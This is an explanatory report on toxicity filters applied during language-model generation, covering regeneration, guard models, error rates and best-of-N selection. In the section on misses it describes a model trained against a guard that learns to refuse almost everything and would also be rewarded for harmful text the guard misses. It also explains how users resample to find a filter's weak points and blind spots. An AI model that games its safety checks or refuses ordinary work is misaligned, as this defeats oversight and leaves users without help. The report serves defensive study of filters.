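# How harmful text gets past toxicity filters applied during generation

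## What a toxicity filter does while a model generates text

A toxicity filter checks the text that a language model produces and holds back whatever looks abusive or otherwise harmful. It relies on a toxicity classifier, a second model that takes a text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be toxic. The filter exists because the first model, the generator, produces text partly by chance. At each step, the generator computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and draws one token according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a polite answer in one run and an insult in the next.

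In the simplest arrangement, called gated generation, the generator writes a whole output, the classifier scores it, and the system shows it to the user only if it scores below a threshold. After rejecting an output, the system may show a refusal, edit the offending passage, generate and score a new output (regeneration, or rejection sampling), or stop after several attempts and show the output with the lowest score.

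Guardrails AI, a company that makes software for checking model output, offers most of these in one product. Its *Toxic Language LLM* (2026) is a filter component that sends each sentence of an output to a language model, by default a version of Claude Haiku, which assesses it under seven categories such as threats, insults and identity attacks. The default threshold is 0.5. The developer chooses what happens after a toxic verdict, and Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* illustrates the choices with a toy filter that looks for two swear words. Suppose the generator returns "damn you!". Under "reask", the software sends the generator a new request with an error message that repeats the output and lists the forbidden words. Another setting limits the number of retries. Under "fix", the software deletes the swear word and returns "you!". Under "refrain", the user gets nothing. Under "noop",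 the software logs the failure but still shows the output. This is the default for *Toxic Language LLM*, so the component does not block toxic outputs unless the developer changes the setting.

In a plain redraw, the generator samples again from the same prompt, so one attempt doesn't affect the next. A reask adds the complaint to the prompt, along with the word list in the toy example. The next attempt may be a civil answer or the same remark with a different word.

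In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) generated up to four continuations of each prompt and stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none qualified, their system returned the lowest-scoring of the four, so the reader always got a text, even when the filter had rejected every one.

### Where the classifier can act

A toxicity classifier can influence each token as the generator chooses it, as well as score the finished output. In PPLM, a method that Welbl and colleagues tested, a small classifier predicts toxicity from the generator's internal representations. The method then shifts those representations to lower the predicted toxicity, while keeping the generator's predictions close to what they would have been. Other methods change the next-token probabilities directly. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*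 (2026) describes them as typically reducing the weight of tokens that are likely to lead to harmful text. Steering of this kind makes toxic text rarer, but it doesn't check the finished output, so it can't block toxic text that is generated anyway.

Streaming classifiers score the partial text as the model generates it, rather than a single token or the finished text. This lets the system cut off an answer midway.

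Regeneration fits best with finished outputs because a system cannot take back words that the user has already read. According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, logging a failed check and raising an error work while text is streaming to the user, but reasking, fixing, filtering and refraining do not.

Many systems also screen the user's prompt, but a harmful prompt is a poor predictor of a harmful response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models and found that at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Only 8.5% of the prompts led any of the models to produce a harmful response. A single language model supplied the labels, so its errors affect the exact figures, but the gap is wide enough that the finding would hold despite many such errors.

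### What the score measures

Most research on toxic output has borrowed its definition from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 for moderating online comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also returns separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service. Its last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

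The definition suits a comment section, where the main worry is people driving each other away. It fits a language model less well, because polite instructions for a crime are neither rude nor likely to end a conversation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the published definition also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while the people who labelled the training data behind the scores were told that either was enough.

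Welbl and colleagues warn that the score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not the severity of the toxicity, so a text that scores 0.7 is not more severely toxic than one that scores 0.5. A mild swear word that nearly every annotator marked as toxic can score close to 1, while a veiled threat that the classifier barely detects may score 0.3. Raising the threshold therefore lets through texts that the classifier labels toxic with less confidence, whether the harm is mild or grave.

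How far one can trust the number even as a probability is in dispute. Welbl and colleagues described Perspective's scores as calibrated, meaning that about 70% of texts with a score of 0.7 should be toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, which no real stream of text resembles. A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Take a score of 0.9 that is exactly right for the half-and-half collection, and apply it to a stream in which 1 text in 100 is toxic. If the toxic and harmless texts are otherwise of the same kind as before, the probability that the text is toxic becomes

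(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083,

or about one in twelve.

The meaning of a threshold can also change over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a version number. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models, was rescored with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way.

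### Guard models

Newer systems mostly use guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or a response is safe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started this pattern in *Llama Guard*, where they further trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. *Opir* (2026) counts WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard among its descendants and says that such models dominate the current generation of safety classifiers.

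A comment classifier receives only a text, whereas Llama Guard receives a conversation, a written policy, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. The policy lists categories of harm and describes what is and isn't acceptable in each. Llama Guard answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. Because that first word is a token, its probability serves as the score.

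This has several advantages over the older tools. The operator can rewrite the policy without retraining anything, and the policy can cover weapons or self-harm as easily as insults. The guard can also treat a user's question differently from an assistant's answer. Inan and colleagues found that none of the existing moderation services did this. The underlying model is also larger and better at interpreting language. Hartmann and colleagues see a drawback in the flexibility, because whoever writes the policy prompt now defines harm, and operators track versions of their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

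Guard models still make many errors. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, compares guards by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. Across seven English benchmarks of model responses, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 83.9 and Llama Guard 3 averaged 70.7. On SafeRLHF, the hardest of the seven for most of the guards, Qwen3Guard scored 70.5 and Llama Guard 3 scored 45.2. Some of the shortfall reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful, since each benchmark follows its own policy. Qwen3Guard therefore has a third label, "controversial", and the operator decides whether to treat texts with that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

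### Counting the errors

A filter can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful output that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a harmless output that scores at or above it. The invented counts below show one round of filtering, without regeneration, on 1,000 outputs.

| | Below threshold: shown | At or above threshold: rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 (misses) | 40 | 50 |
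| Harmless | 912 | 38 (false alarms) | 950 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that score below the threshold, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The leak rate is the share of outputs shown to users that are harmful, here 10 of 922, or about 1.1%. An operator who quotes the leak rate and a critic who quotes the miss rate can both be right about the same filter. The leak rate also depends on how often the generator produces harmful text. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs were harmful instead of 50, and the classifier had the same error rates, the miss rate would stay at 20% but the leak rate would rise to about 2.3%.

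Lowering the threshold makes the filter reject more harmful text, but also more harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the same trade-off for guards that screen prompts. A guard that relies heavily on keywords catches many unsafe prompts but also blocks harmless users, while a permissive guard lets unsafe requests through.

### How a harmful text comes to score low

Some misses are chance errors. Every classifier is unreliable near its threshold, and two equally obvious insults may score 0.55 and 0.45 for no predictable reason.

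Other errors depend on wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) use the term "label flip" for a change of verdict when a text is reworded but keeps its meaning. Their opening example is a pair of harmless refusals. A guard model gave 0.02 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.59 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", where a high score means harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the second is a false alarm. A flip in the other direction lets through a harmful text that the filter would have caught in its original wording.

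A blind spot is a kind of harmful text that the classifier systematically misses. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API regularly misses implicit hate speech, which a reader needs background knowledge to recognise. They also cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A threshold low enough to catch the Hindi word would also flag ordinary conversation.

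The 20% miss rate in the table above could come from a classifier that misses any harmful text with a probability of one in five, or from one that catches all 40 open insults and none of the 10 veiled ones. If users or topics change so that the generator produces mostly veiled insults, the first classifier's miss rate stays the same, while the second's rises towards 100%. Regeneration does not prevent these misses, because it begins only after a rejection and stops at the first output that scores low, even if that output is harmful.

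It also matters whether the user is trying to get harmful text past the filter. Often the user asks an ordinary question, and the generator happens to produce something harmful that the classifier scores low. The miss rate measured on typical outputs is a fair guide in those cases. But a user who wants harmful text can try many requests and keep whatever gets through. For that user, the average miss rate matters much less than whether the filter has a weak point and how long it takes to find.

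The search can also happen in training, without anyone intending harm, when developers reward a generator for outputs that the filter accepts. The Qwen Team did this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, rewarding it only for responses that Qwen3Guard labelled safe. On a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts, the share of responses that a separate, much larger model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7% in Qwen3-4B's non-reasoning mode. The share of refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Refusing nearly everything is a harmless but useless way to satisfy a filter. But because the reward depended only on Qwen3Guard's label, a harmful response that Qwen3Guard mistakenly labelled safe would have received the same reward.

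## What regenerating does to the share of harmful text shown

Regeneration gives users an answer where a plain filter would give them a refusal. Some of those extra answers are harmful. To calculate how many for a given prompt, let h be the probability that the generator's output is harmful, m the miss rate, and f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless outputs that the classifier rejects).

On any one try, the generator produces a harmful output that passes the filter with probability hm, and a harmless output that passes with probability (1 − h)(1 − f). The probability that the output passes at all is the sum of the two:

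a = hm + (1 − h)(1 − f).

If the system regenerates until something passes, the probability that the user sees harmful text is

L = hm / a.

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful answers (m) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (f), and 5% of the answers to an ordinary prompt are harmful (h). Then the probability that an answer passes the filter is a = 0.005 + 0.931 = 0.936, and the share of shown answers that are harmful, L, is about 0.5%, compared with 5% without a filter.

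The same result is easier to read as odds:

L / (1 − L) = h / (1 − h) × m / (1 − f).

The last factor depends only on the classifier and is about 0.1 here, so the filter cuts the odds of harm roughly tenfold, whatever the prompt. On the ordinary prompt, odds of 1 to 19 become about 1 to 186. A hard prompt is one the generator rarely answers acceptably. With h = 95%, the odds start at 19 to 1 and end at about 1.9 to 1, so 66% of accepted outputs are harmful. With this classifier, most accepted outputs are harmful once h exceeds 91%.

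*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a version of this formula for mathematical reasoning, with a checker that never rejects a correct solution. The share of wrong solutions among those that pass grows as the model gets weaker and doesn't depend on the number of samples.

### The number of tries and the fallback

Real systems stop after some number of tries, K. All K outputs fail with probability (1 − a)^K, so if the system then refuses, the user sees harmful text with probability

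L × (1 − (1 − a)^K).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the corresponding formula for the chance that a system submits a correct answer, and shows that this chance never falls as the number of samples grows. The chance of showing harmful text never falls either. On the ordinary prompt, regenerating raises it only from 0.50% with one try to 0.53% with unlimited tries, because 94% of first tries pass.

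Regenerating greatly affects the share of harmful text shown for the hard prompt. The first three columns of results below are for a system that refuses after the last failed try. The last column is for a system that instead shows the lowest-scoring try, as Welbl and colleagues' system did.

| Tries | Harmful text | Harmless text | Refusal | Harmful text if the lowest-scoring try replaces the refusal |
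|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 85.6% | 95% |
| 4 | 30.6% | 15.8% | 53.7% | 84% |
| 10 | 52.0% | 26.8% | 21.1% | 73% |
| Unlimited | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 66% |

If the system refuses when every try is rejected, going from one try to ten raises the chance of showing harmful text from 9.5% to 52%, because the extra tries replace refusals with answers, about two-thirds of which are harmful. If the system instead shows the lowest-scoring try when all are rejected, more tries lower the chance of harm, because it shows a rejected text less often. However, this system still shows harmful text more often than the one that refuses, at any finite number of tries. With four tries, its chance of showing harmful text is 84%, of which about 31 points come from harmful texts the classifier misses and about 53 from showing rejected texts. Choosing the lowest score among four rejected texts makes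 almost no difference, because nearly everything the classifier rejects on a hard prompt is harmful.

Designers have a reason to avoid refusals, since a refusal is useless to someone with a harmless question. *SafeSpec* (2026) describes a method that, when a safety check fails, draws several candidates for the next step of the answer and keeps the one with the best safety score. The method can also return to a point before the text went wrong and continue from there. If that starting point is safer, h is lower for the next draw, which makes this a better use of a retry than drawing again from the same distribution.

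Users can add their own tries by resending a request. On the ordinary prompt, someone who asks 100 times has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. A low h is also easy to mistake for zero when testers check only one output per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful queries, without an output filter. It found 6 to 60 times as many queries with at least one harmful output as it did when it generated a single output per query by always taking the most probable token.

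### Retries fall on the hardest prompts

A system that serves many users receives prompts with different values of h. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 is hard, with h = 95%, and the others are ordinary. If the system refuses after one blocked try, the leak rate is 0.64%. If it allows ten tries, the leak rate is 1.05%, and the hard prompts account for about half of the harmful texts users see.

Each rejection makes it more likely that the prompt is hard, because the classifier rejects 85.6% of outputs on hard prompts and 6.4% on ordinary ones. The probability that the prompt is hard rises from 1% before any rejection to 12% after one, 64% after two and 96% after three, so almost all fourth tries are on hard prompts.

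*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in code generation. The researchers checked programs with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs. A miss was a program that passed these tests but failed a larger set. The miss rate rose with the number of attempts because the models solved the easy tasks early and left the hard ones for later. It rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gently for Code Llama, a difference the researchers could not explain.

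They also give a simple model of the process, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The generator solves easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, 87% of the time, and hard tasks, which make up the rest, 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the faulty ones. Under this model, faulty programs make up 16% of those that pass on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

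This gives a reason to stop early even if computation is free. Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct program as worth 1 and subtracted a penalty for a faulty one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

The same reasoning applies to the mixture of ordinary and hard prompts. Let a harmless answer be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a harmful answer −10. On an ordinary prompt, a try is worth 0.931 − 10 × 0.005 = 0.88 on average. On a hard prompt, it is worth 0.049 − 10 × 0.095 = −0.90. After one rejection, the probability that the prompt is ordinary is 88%, so a second try is worthwhile. After two rejections, the probability is 36% and a third try is worth less than a refusal on average, so the operator should refuse after two tries.

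Leak rates are also harder to measure when the filter rejects more continuations for some prompts than for others. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues describe a filter built at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to block story continuations in which a character was injured. If it rejected 100 tries in a row, the system returned nothing. Their classifiers rejected about 25% of random continuations but 50–60% of those the generator proposed during regeneration. The second figure is higher because acceptance rates varied between prompts, and the prompts with more rejections also got more retries.

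An ordinary test set has one output per prompt, so prompts whose outputs the classifier usually rejects seldom appear among the accepted outputs. With regeneration, most of these prompts eventually get an accepted output. If the classifier also misses harmful text more often on these prompts, a plain count from the test set underestimates the leak rate. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by generating 100 new continuations per prompt to estimate its acceptance rate, then weighting the prompt by the inverse of that rate, so a prompt with a 5% acceptance rate counts 20 times.

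For their first classifier, the corrected leak rate was 3.0 in 100,000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7. Applying the formula for L to the overall rates in the same test set gives about 2.8 in 100,000, so the correction made little difference. Both figures are uncertain because the classifier missed only two of the 2,447 injurious texts in the set. Ziegler and colleagues warn that they probably failed to sample a few misses on heavily weighted prompts, which would make the true leak rate substantially higher.

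### How filtering changes the kind of harm

When a classifier has a blind spot, filtering also changes the mix of harmful text that users see. Suppose that 90% of a generator's harmful outputs are explicit and the classifier misses 1% of those. The other 10% are implicit, which means that they convey harm by implication, stereotype or irony, without slurs, insults or profanity. The classifier misses 60% of those. The overall miss rate is

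0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 6.9%,

and implicit texts make up 0.06 / 0.069, or 87%, of the harmful outputs that get through. The generator wrote nine explicit texts for every implicit one, but users see nearly seven implicit texts for every explicit one. An operator who checks the displayed outputs for swear words will find very little wrong.

If the generator's harmful outputs become half explicit and half implicit, the miss rate rises to 30.5%. With h = 5% and f = 2%, the leak rate rises from about 0.4% to 1.6%, even though the generator is no more harmful overall and the classifier hasn't changed. Training the generator against the filter could cause this shift, as could a reask with a list of forbidden words.

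Individual prompts can differ just as much. If two hard prompts both have h = 95%, but one draws only explicit abuse and the other only implicit abuse, then with unlimited tries the user sees harmful text 16% of the time on the explicit prompt and 92% of the time on the implicit one. Most of that 92% comes from the first try, when harmful text already gets through 57% of the time.

### When the tries are not independent

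The formula assumes that every try on a prompt is a fresh draw with the same h, and that the classifier misses a harmful draw with the same probability m, whatever happened on earlier tries. A plain redraw fits the first assumption, but a reask can raise or lower h. If the generator returns almost the same text each time, the classifier will usually give the same result, and ten tries may have the effect of only one or two.

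The assumption about m is reasonable only if m is specific to the prompt. An average over all prompts hides the difference between the explicit and implicit cases above. The misses on an implicit prompt share a cause, so regenerating offers little protection.

An operator might add a second classifier to catch what the first one misses. If each missed 10% of harmful outputs independently, both would miss only 1%, but real checkers' errors can be far from independent. In Iyengar's data, eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, voting cut that rate by a quarter.

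Voting amplifies the majority view, so it helps when most judges reject a wrong answer and does harm when most accept it. Toxicity classifiers may share more or fewer errors than these judges do, so an operator can't multiply the classifiers' miss rates without first checking that their errors are independent.

The miss rate also depends on the generator. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming tasks with fixed tests. The share of faulty programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and was closely correlated with the models' ability. Stronger models presumably make subtler mistakes. Iyengar also tested 19 models that score mathematics answers. For 16 of them, the stronger of two generators got more of its wrong answers past a fixed threshold. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that the same share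 of its correct answers passed. These results concern correctness rather than toxicity, but they are a good reason to measure m again whenever the generator changes.

### Choosing the best of N

Many systems use best-of-N, which means they generate a fixed number of outputs, N, and keep the one that a scoring model rates best. This differs from taking the first accepted output, because a later output can replace an acceptable earlier one. If a harmful text gets the lowest toxicity score in the batch, the system keeps it even when the batch contains harmless texts.

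Rho and Lee (2025) argue in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that on hard prompts, best-of-N makes false acceptances more likely as N grows. A false acceptance occurs when the winning output is unacceptable but the scoring model rates it as acceptable. Adding an unacceptable output to a batch, while the number of acceptable outputs stays fixed, can only raise the chance of a false acceptance or leave it unchanged. If an unacceptable output was already winning, the new one either leaves it in place or beats it with an even better score. If an acceptable output was winning, the new one may displace it. On a hard prompt almost every additional output is unacceptable, so this effect dominates.

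The argument doesn't extend to very large N, because acceptable outputs eventually turn up as well. Iyengar shows that the result then depends on what share of the highest-scoring outputs are good. In his data, choosing the answer with the top score from Weaver, a combination of many checkers, was right 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single judge call.

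Rho and Lee tested their argument on film reviews. They trained a small language model (270 million parameters) to continue reviews in a positive tone, and counted a continuation as acceptable if an existing sentiment classifier rated it positive. They then trained a scoring model on 10,000 simulated choices. In each, an artificial annotator picked one of two continuations or rejected both. The option to reject both let the scoring model learn to separate acceptable from unacceptable text, as well as to rank continuations.

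On what Rho and Lee describe as 1,000 test prompts, the scoring model rated 104 unacceptable winners as acceptable with N = 1 and 210 with N = 32. They call these "false positives" because a positive verdict in their paper means that the text is acceptable, but this report calls them misses. The average sentiment of the winners improved over the same range, so a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that a larger N was better.

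The experiment is small, and its labels come from a sentiment classifier instead of people. Unenthusiastic film reviews are also very different from abuse. The counts cover all the test prompts, not just the hard ones that the argument is about. The detailed results for N = 32 add up to 2,000 outputs, twice the stated number of prompts, so the rate per prompt is unclear. The doubling still fits the argument's prediction, and it occurred without any attempt to fool the scoring model.

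### Stricter thresholds and refusals

Rho and Lee make the threshold stricter as the number of draws grows. If a single output on a hard prompt passes 10% of the time, at least one of 32 draws passes the same threshold 97% of the time. Bringing that back to 10% requires a threshold that only about 1 output in 300 passes. Rho and Lee set their thresholds this way, using the scores of outputs on prompts that a statistical test had identified as hard. On a scale reversed so that higher scores are worse, a single output had to score below 0 to pass, the best of 16 below −0.599, and the best of 32 below −0.748.

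The system generated 16 outputs, checked the best one, and generated another 16 only if that one failed. Misses fell from 210 to 63. With the threshold fixed at 0, the same two-batch procedure ran 22% faster than ordinary best-of-32 but produced 225 misses, so batching alone does not explain the drop.

A system that refuses when nothing passes would lose many more acceptable texts under the strict version. By Rho and Lee's counts, the strict version turned away 548 acceptable winners, compared with 74 for ordinary best-of-32, and would show users 1,116 texts instead of 1,749. Rho and Lee describe the loss in quality as negligible, but they base this on average sentiment, which fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. Misses fell by 70%, but the leak rate would fall by only about half, from 12.0% to 5.6%, because fewer texts would be shown.

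A stricter threshold lowers L only if it cuts the miss rate m by a larger proportion than the share of harmless text that passes, so that m / (1 − f) falls. That is likely for explicit abuse, but it can fail to happen in a blind spot. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the miss rate on implicit abuse from 60% to 50% but also cuts the share of harmless text that passes from 98% to 70%. The ratio rises from 0.61 to 0.71. Each try is less likely to show harmful text, because less text passes overall, but a larger share of what passes is harmful. With enough retries, users would see more harmful text than before. In this case, the operator has to limit the number of tries as well as tighten the threshold.

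Operators can also test thresholds on labelled examples, choose one, and refuse whenever an output fails it. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives such a procedure for wrong answers. For each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and computes an upper limit on the true error rate. With no errors among 300 accepted examples, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1%. If no threshold meets the target error rate, the procedure returns none.

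The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same source. The operator of a system that regenerates would therefore need to test the texts that remain after all the retries, because testing first drafts gives too little weight to hard prompts. The mix of prompts must also stay the same. In the earlier example with 1% hard prompts, unlimited retries give a leak rate of 1.2%. If the share of hard prompts rises to 10%, the leak rate rises to 7.1% with the same generator, classifier and threshold.

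## DeepMind's filtered language model: lower scores and human judgement

The calculations so far treat the harmfulness of each output as known, but someone has to measure it, usually with another classifier. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran an early full test of regeneration and checked the results with both a classifier and human raters. The experiment is dated, since its generator had 1.4 billion parameters and had learned only to continue web text, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. But researchers still use the same measures, and the test exposed a problem that newer classifiers share, which is that once a filter works well, high toxicity scores become a poor guide to whether the remaining text is harmful.

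### The filter and the measures

The filter used BERT, a small language model often adapted for classification. Welbl and colleagues trained it further on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, to predict what share of annotators had called a comment toxic. It classified 96.8% of the validation comments correctly. The procedure described earlier used BERT's scores, with up to four tries, a threshold of 0.01 and a fallback to the lowest-scoring output. The researchers then scored the results with Perspective API to avoid evaluating outputs with the same model that had selected them.

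They also tried two other methods. One removed documents from the generator's training data if Perspective API gave them a high score, and its strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. The other was PPLM, which steers the generator's internal representations as it writes.

The prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts*, for which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected about 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts score 0.5 or more and count as toxic. Half of the full sentences scored that high, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are the openings of toxic sentences, which makes these prompts harder than everyday text.

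For each prompt, the generator writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The filtered system makes up to four tries at each continuation. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 toxicity scores, averaged over all prompts. Probability of toxicity, which the table gives, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
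|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Regeneration | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Strictest training-data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Training-data filter and regeneration | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Regeneration beat each of the other methods used alone, and it left the generator unchanged. Its effect on single outputs was probably larger, proportionally, than the table shows. If a share q of single continuations score above 0.5, and all prompts of a kind are alike, the probability of toxicity is 1 − (1 − q)^25. On toxic prompts, where that probability fell from 0.87 to 0.31, q then falls from 7.8% to 1.5%. On non-toxic prompts, q falls from 2.3% to 0.2%. Real prompts differ, so these figures are rough.

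A text that Perspective API scored above 0.5 could still reach the output in two ways. BERT might score it below 0.01, or BERT might reject all four tries and the fallback might return it anyway. The measure does not distinguish between the two. A year earlier, Gehman and colleagues had found 327 prompts on which all their models, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation with a score of 0.9.

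A 20-token limit can cut a harmless word short and leave a swear word at the end. Welbl and colleagues therefore repeated the test with up to 100 tokens and removed unfinished sentences. The results were similar. Regeneration lowered the probability of toxicity from 0.86 to 0.29 on toxic prompts and from 0.37 to 0.02 on non-toxic ones.

### What human raters found

Because the scores were so close to zero, Welbl and colleagues suspected that they had reached the limit of what the measure could show, so they turned to human judgement. There was already some reason to doubt Perspective API, since Gehman and colleagues had agreed with its ratings on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

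The DeepMind researchers prepared 300 continuations for each version of their system and showed each one to at least three people from a pool of 49. The raters also saw the prompt, and marked the continuation as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or "not sure". The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers, about 1% of them all. A continuation's human score was the share of the remaining raters who called it toxic or very toxic.

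Agreement among the raters was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for the unfiltered model and 0.48 overall. The instructions didn't settle how to rate several kinds of text, including sarcasm, news about war and crime, quoted abuse, and rudeness towards hateful groups. When the classifier and the raters differ on such texts, the classifier isn't clearly wrong.

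Across versions of the system, the average human score and Perspective API's average score fell roughly together, so filtering did reduce toxicity as people see it. But among the continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75, the average human score dropped to near zero as filtering got stronger, while Perspective API's average stayed at around 0.85. Most of the remaining high scores were therefore false alarms. The evidence is weakest for the strongest filtering, which combined all three methods, because it left only three continuations above 0.75 to rate.

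These false alarms include a beer review, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, which scored 0.95. Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring examples from one heavily filtered version of the model. Five of them probably scored high because they contain a word, such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur.

This can happen even if Perspective API's error rates stay the same. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 500 of 10,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 495, of which 400 are toxic. If a filter then cuts the number of toxic outputs to 20 in 10,000, Perspective API flags about 116, of which only 16 are toxic. The number of toxic outputs has fallen 25-fold, but the number flagged has fallen only about fourfold. A developer who keeps filtering to lower the number flagged will mostly remove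 harmless text.

The same pattern appears in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), which studies methods that change a model's weights to stop it giving unsafe answers. On English prompts, a safety classifier flagged 84 responses from the model Qwen2-7B as unsafe before the edit and 7 after it. Two human annotators counted 88 before and 3 after, so the classifier underestimated the reduction. By the annotators' count, at least four of the seven responses flagged after the edit were false alarms, although the classifier and the annotators agreed on 96% of the responses.

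### Harmful text that scored low

Neither the automatic scores nor the ratings give much information about harmful text that the filter missed. A random sample from a filtered model would have contained hardly any high-scoring texts, so Welbl and colleagues oversampled them. They sorted the texts into four bands by the score of the prompt and continuation together, then took 35% of each sample from each of the two bands below 0.5 and 15% from each of the two above. They weighted the ratings to correct for this when calculating averages.

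Weighting removes the distortion, but the sample of low-scoring texts is still small. Only about 105 of the 300 texts for each version scored below 0.25. Even if the raters had found none of them toxic, the true share of toxic texts in that range could still have been as high as 2.8%, at 95% confidence. Welbl and colleagues report no miss rate, even though most of the text that users of a well-filtered system see is low-scoring.

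### Identity terms and dialects

False alarms affect some groups more than others. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5 for toxicity. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5. The same share for "muslim" was 3.9% with the unfiltered model and 11.7% with the strictly filtered one. One of the researchers read 50 random continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

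Perspective API's scores also differed by dialect. It gave a score above 0.5 to 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African-American English, compared with 15.4% of tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. When they used the tweets as prompts for the unfiltered model, the probability of toxicity was 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English. Human raters saw no clear difference between the two sets of continuations, giving them average scores of 0.11 and 0.10.

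A generator trained on data filtered in this way is worse at modelling text by and about these groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this with loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to each actual next token, so higher is worse. Filtering the training data raised the loss on every kind of text they tested. The loss rose more for African-American English than for White-aligned English, and more for text about actresses than about male actors. Among four ethnic groups, it rose most for text about Hispanic Americans.

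These costs come from models trained on filtered data. A biased regeneration filter could do similar damage by rejecting each draft on a topic, and loss would barely register it. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a system that accepts every text the classifier passes, accepts a rejected text with a small probability ε, and otherwise draws again. If the generator writes a text x with probability p(x), the filtered system shows it with probability

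p(x) × c(x) / Z,

where c(x) is 1 for a text that passes and ε for one that doesn't, and Z is the average chance of acceptance. Since c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, the new probability is at least ε × p(x). After taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, the loss per token can rise by at most

−(1/n) ln ε.

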